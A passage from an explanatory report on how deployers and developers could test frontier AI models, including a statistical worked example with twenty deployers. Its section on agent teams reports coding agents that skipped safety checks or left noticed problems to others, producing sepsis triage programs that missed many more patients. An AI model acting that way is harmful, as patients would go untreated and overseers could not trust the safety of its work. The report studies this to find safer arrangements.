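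Performance also depends on the deployer's settings. Many models let the deployer choose how much the model reasons before answering, and more reasoning costs more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on all 16 in 35.3% of families at its low effort setting and 67.6% at its highest. A deployer that uses the low setting to save money therefore cannot rely on a score from the highest one. A central tester can publish both scores, though, as Kelly and colleagues do.

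The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but their consistency can't be compared with the models' because nobody asked them the variants or repeated any questions.

### One agent or a team of nine

Deployers increasingly use several AI agents together, and the way they arrange the agents can change how safely the whole system behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

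In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

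No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. Staying within the budget means treating no more than 14 patients, and so missing at least half of the cases. The agents had to choose between the goals, and the test measured which one they favored.

Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs written by teams caught fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower, or 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 100 test patients. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

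The researchers examined the agents' transcripts and found that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's job. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program.

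A hospital that assembled such a team might blame the model for the missed cases, although the same model was much more cautious when working alone. The researchers found the fault without involving a hospital and have released the software so that others can test different teams. Developers could therefore test common arrangements before release and recommend safer ones.

The study could not test every arrangement, and its results do not generalise easily. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on another. The study also covered only Claude models, and both of its programming tasks were chosen because earlier research had found a gap there. A deployer with a different team still has to test that team.

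### How well the medical comparison holds

Frontier models differ from medical ones in ways that matter for a testbed.

A developer of a frontier model typically serves the **same weights** to every customer, so a fault that one deployer finds in the model itself is likely to affect others, and one repair can reach them all. In medicine, Epic's sepsis model is slightly different at every hospital that retrains it, and breast screening services needed different thresholds for different machines. Sharing results is therefore more valuable for frontier models than in medicine. A bad update can also affect every customer in the same week, as the GPT-4o update did, whereas the software upgrades in Aberdeen had only a local effect.

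Deployments differ instead in the instructions and permissions around the model, which correspond to a hospital's scanner and ward routine and can vary more than scanners do. An agent that only drafts payments and one that sends them can make the same mistake with very different consequences. Access differs too. Linford (2026) reports in *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* that OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced hacking abilities to chosen partners, so a partner and an ordinary customer could get different results from what looks like the same model. Deployers would need to record their tools, filters and reasoning settings with each result, as hospitals can record their scanner's software version.

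**The pace of new versions** is the greatest practical difficulty. Many American health organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model seven years after its release. By contrast, researchers finished writing the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* in late July, and by the time the results appeared in November, 16 of the 18 models tested were ones released after the questions were finished. At Epoch, the leading Claude and GPT models tied in October, but their successors were 17 points apart in November, though the tasks may have changed somewhat between the rounds. A testbed that took two months to report would often describe a model its members had already replaced. Deployers would have to keep their tasks ready and run them within days of a release, which is hard when people grade the answers.

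Medicine is only a partial guide to handling disputed answers. Hospitals disagree about the definition of sepsis, but a patient's later records can settle some cases. No comparable records can settle whether a graph is too cluttered or a research plan is worth following. Two organisations could grade identical work differently because one has stricter managers.

Comparing models within each organisation removes part of this problem. If the same staff grade two models on the same tasks, without knowing which model produced which answer, a strict grader marks both down, so the difference between the models' scores is easier to compare across organisations than either score alone. The chest X-ray studies pointed to a similar solution, scoring each hospital separately before combining results.

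### Tests that deployers should not run

A panel of deployers is the wrong group to establish what an attacker could do with a model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to Linford, OpenAI says Astra can find weaknesses in real-world software and combine them into an attack without human help. OpenAI could decide before the launch who should have these abilities only because it already knew about them.

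To learn everything a model can do, a tester has to switch off its safeguards. No developer could sensibly send that version to twenty companies. Such a test also needs specialists and an isolated network, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. If a bank asked the ordinary version to attack the bank's own systems, the model might refuse. That would show that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do without it.

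A central test of a model's hacking ability cannot show how well a particular company would defend itself. A company with a security team could add that evidence by working with an authorised tester to check whether its staff notice the kind of attack used in the test.

Testing for deliberate misuse should also be central, because attackers search for wording that gets past a safeguard, and a deployer's ordinary tasks contain nothing like it. The testing firms in Singapore attacked their customers' chatbots, which is a sensible way to check an application's filters. But if each deployer had to find the same weaknesses in the underlying model, they would duplicate most of the work, and many more people would know how to exploit those weaknesses.

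A panel runs too few tasks to detect very rare harms. Even after a thousand tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, under the rule for clean records explained earlier. A harm that occurs in one conversation in a million would have affected about 500 people a week in early 2025 if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had just one conversation a week. Developers can search for such cases in records of real use or try to provoke them.

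Only people with early access can provide the information the public needs about a model before its release. Developers already give some deployers early access. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens trying GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before its launch, and highly praised the model's engineering ability. But when a developer picks the testers, and each tester decides what to try and what to publish, their reports cannot show how often the model falls short.

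### A worked example with twenty deployers

A hypothetical panel has 20 deployers, each with 50 private tasks taken from its own work. A developer plans to release model A, and a competitor already sells model B. Each deployer runs both models on its tasks in its own application, and its staff mark each result as acceptable or not without knowing which model produced it.

| Acceptable results | Model A | Model B |
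|---|---|---|
| An insurer | 22 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| A law firm | 42 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| A logistics company | 42 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Each of the other 17 | 42 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| All 20 deployers | 820 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 |

Both models average 82%, so a central test with one pooled score for all 1,000 tasks would show no difference between them. But the insurer would get almost twice as many acceptable results from model B.

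Real scores would vary more. With 50 tasks and a true rate of 84%, 20 results would typically range from about 74% to 94% by chance alone. A score of 32 out of 50 or lower would occur only about once in 2,000 tests, so the weak results in the table are probably not due to chance, though their size is less certain. The insurer's true rate with model A could be anywhere from 31% to 58%, so the insurer should confirm the result on new tasks before signing a contract.

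The panel would not need to share the tasks themselves. It could divide the information as follows:

| | The deployer | Other members | The developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | All of its own | None | Examples that a deployer chooses to give | None |
| Scores | Its own | Every score, without names | Every score for their own model, with the type of work | The average, the spread and the lowest score |
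| Model version, tools and settings | Its own | All, without names | All, without names | A summary |

Removing names doesn't fully protect members, because if a panel has only one insurer, readers will know that any score for insurance work belongs to that company. The organisers would have to recruit several insurers or describe the work more vaguely. Each deployer also has to send its tasks to the developers' computers, unless the panel uses sealed hardware like that in the Gemini test.

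The organisers' most useful next step before release would be to find out why model A failed at the insurer. They could ask the insurer to run the same tasks with simple standard instructions instead of its own. If the results improved, the problem would be how the insurer's instructions worked with model A, and the insurer could rewrite them. If the results stayed poor, the model would be the more likely cause. Its developer could then write similar insurance tasks, add them to its central test and decide whether to repair the model, delay it or release it with a warning.

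Once the developer had done that, the central test would include the insurance tasks for every later version, and the insurer would have less need to repeat the full exercise. The panel would have helped mainly by finding a kind of work the central test had left out.

Grading time would limit how often the panel could do this. If each result took ten minutes to grade, a deployer would need about 17 hours to grade 100 results, and the whole panel would need more than 330. Members might accept that for a major release, if someone paid for it, but not for every new version.

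After release, the table would mostly help the deployers choose a model. The insurer would buy model B, and the law firm and the logistics company would buy model A. The other 17 could choose based on price. If every deployer picked the model that suited it, the panel's average would rise only from 82% to 84%, but the insurer would get 20 more acceptable results out of 50 from model B than from model A.

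The same tasks could also reveal a bad update. Suppose a new version of model A fails six of a deployer's 50 tasks that the old version passed, and passes none that the old version failed. If the two versions were equally good, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Among 20 deployers, one could still see such a result by chance, so the organisers should ask for a second run before warning anyone.

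A deployer can act on such a warning only while the old version is available. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could run their exam on it, and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A deployer in that position would need a contract that guaranteed enough notice to run its 50 tasks before the switch.
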